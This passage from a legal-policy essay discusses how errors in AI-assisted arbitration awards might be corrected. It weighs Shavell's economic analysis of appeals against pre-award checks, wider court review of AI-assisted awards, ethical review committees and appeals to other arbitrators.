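Checking every draft is wasteful if most are right. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, uses this point to make an economic case for appeals. Losing parties know something about whether the decision was wrong. If appeals come mainly from parties with a good complaint, a second tribunal hears only a fraction of the cases, and appeals may reduce errors at lower cost than trying to improve every first decision.

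This reasoning applies to many AI errors. The builder whose fallback defence is missing from the award knows that it raised the defence, so it can spot the omission without knowing that a model wrote the passage. The argument is weaker for a dispute over which witness to believe, where most losers feel wronged whether or not the arbitrator made a mistake.

Appeals also attract weak claims, because the appellant pays only part of the cost. In an example from *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010), a reversal is worth $250,000 and an appeal costs $100,000, of which the appellant pays $40,000. The appeal is worth its full cost only if the chance of success is above 40%, but the appellant expects to gain from filing if the chance is above 16%. If the loser paid both sides' lawyers, as mostly happens in England, the appellant's threshold would rise to about 22%. If each side paid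 its own lawyers and AI cut the appellant's cost to $10,000, the threshold would fall to 4%.

According to Shavell, about three quarters of appeals in the United States fail. The next table uses that rate to compare appeals with a pre-award check. It assumes that 50 of 1,000 awards would be wrong, that having both sides' lawyers comment on a draft costs £3,000, and that an appeal costs everyone involved £60,000.

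| Scheme | Total cost | Wrong awards left |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers check every draft and catch half the errors | £3 million | 25 |
| 40 of the 50 losers with a wrong award appeal, and 32 win | £2.4 million | 18 |
| Another 120 losers appeal against correct awards, and 6 win | £9.6 million | 24 |

Appeals are better value than the check if losing parties judge the strength of their own cases well. With a realistic number of weak appeals, they achieve about the same as the check but cost three times as much. They do little for small claims, because few parties would spend £60,000 to recover £85,000.

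Shavell suggests a cheap screening stage before a full appeal. In his example, where screening costs the court $20,000, it is the better option when the chance of success is between 23% and 69%, and a direct appeal is better above that. The permission stage for English appeals on a point of law is similar, but parties cannot skip it even when the error is obvious.

The prospect of an appeal might also make arbitrators more careful, since few want another tribunal to expose their mistakes. But it could make an arbitrator who expects someone else to fix those mistakes less careful.

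### Wider review for AI-assisted awards alone

Legislators could leave ordinary awards final and open only AI-assisted ones to court review. The best argument for this is that the parties consented to finality in return for an arbitrator's own judgment, which they did not get if a model supplied much of it. Review could also expose faults that a tool has repeated in many awards, because court judgments are usually public.

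In *The Silicon Arbiter*, Evans (2026), a Boston lawyer, argues that US federal arbitration law does not cover awards that AI produces without a human arbitrator, because its words, like "corruption" and "partiality", assume a human decision-maker. If Congress decides to allow such awards, he wants it to add malfunction, systematic bias and processing failures as grounds for review, and to let judges examine the system as well as the award.

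He does not propose the same for AI-assisted awards, provided a human arbitrator exercises independent judgment. He considers the AAA's AI Arbitrator permissible by that standard. But he writes that a review is cosmetic if the arbitrator lacks the time, expertise or information to evaluate the draft, and the parties usually can't find out whether that was so.

The main objection is that such a law would treat the same mistake differently depending on whether a person or a model made it. An owner who lost because of a misread damages cap could appeal if the mistake was a model's, but would have no remedy if it was the arbitrator's. Ast argues in the debate on Kluwer Arbitration Blog that procedure should be about "outcomes, not origins", and that it is hard to say what counts as machine-written when every word processor offers AI drafting. If a model is more accurate than the arbitrator, the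 law would also expose the more accurate awards to more litigation.

Arbitrators would also have a reason to hide their use of AI, since admitting it would make their awards easier to attack. The careful arbitrators who disclose it would therefore face most of the challenges. A party that wanted to appeal would first have to prove that the arbitrator used AI, with evidence as poor as John LaPaglia's.

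Opponents of wider court review also argue that it would change the arbitration itself. The drafters of the Revised Uniform Arbitration Act, whose comments appear in the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Enact the Revised Uniform Arbitration Act*, warned that arbitrators would have to write detailed conclusions of law, transcripts would become standard, and lawyers would spend much of their time preparing the record for an appeal. Even parties with no complaint would pay for this. *Appeals in Arbitration* also prefers the Model Law's ban on appeals, on the ground that it best respects the parties' choice. That argument is less persuasive when the parties have asked for an appeal, which US federal courts refuse to hear under *Hall Street*.

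International reform would be slow. The three experts in the Kluwer Arbitration Blog debate agree that the New York Convention does not need rewriting. One of them, the law professor Pietro Ortolani, sees little interest in amending it and warns that an amendment could leave some member states bound by the old version and others by the new one. A seat could still widen its own grounds for annulment without amending the treaty, but it might lose business to other seats.

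The Kluwer Arbitration Blog post *AI Ethical Review Committees and the Future of Responsible AI* makes a milder proposal. A committee of arbitrators, computer scientists and other experts would advise the tribunal on its use of AI within 7 to 14 days before the award, and a separate panel could later report to a court. According to the post, this would work only if arbitrators disclosed their AI use, and nobody would have to follow the advice. The committee would look mainly at how the tribunal used AI, so it could easily approve a careful process even if it led to a misreading of the contract.

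An appeal to other arbitrators avoids several of these problems. It needs no new statute, it can cover both human and AI errors, and the drafters of the uniform act preferred it to wider court review. Institutions could make it the default for AI-led cases, with a short screening stage to keep out weak appeals. It is currently unavailable where parties have the least choice. The AAA's optional appeal rules exclude standard, non-negotiable agreements between a business and a consumer, according to Anderson Kill (2023).

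Even if appeals were common and often succeeded, checks before the award would have to catch most errors. Suppose half of the parties with a wrong award appealed and 60% of them won, far more than any court achieves for errors on the merits. Reducing wrong awards from 5% to 1% would then require those checks to catch 71% of the errors, compared with 80% without appeals.
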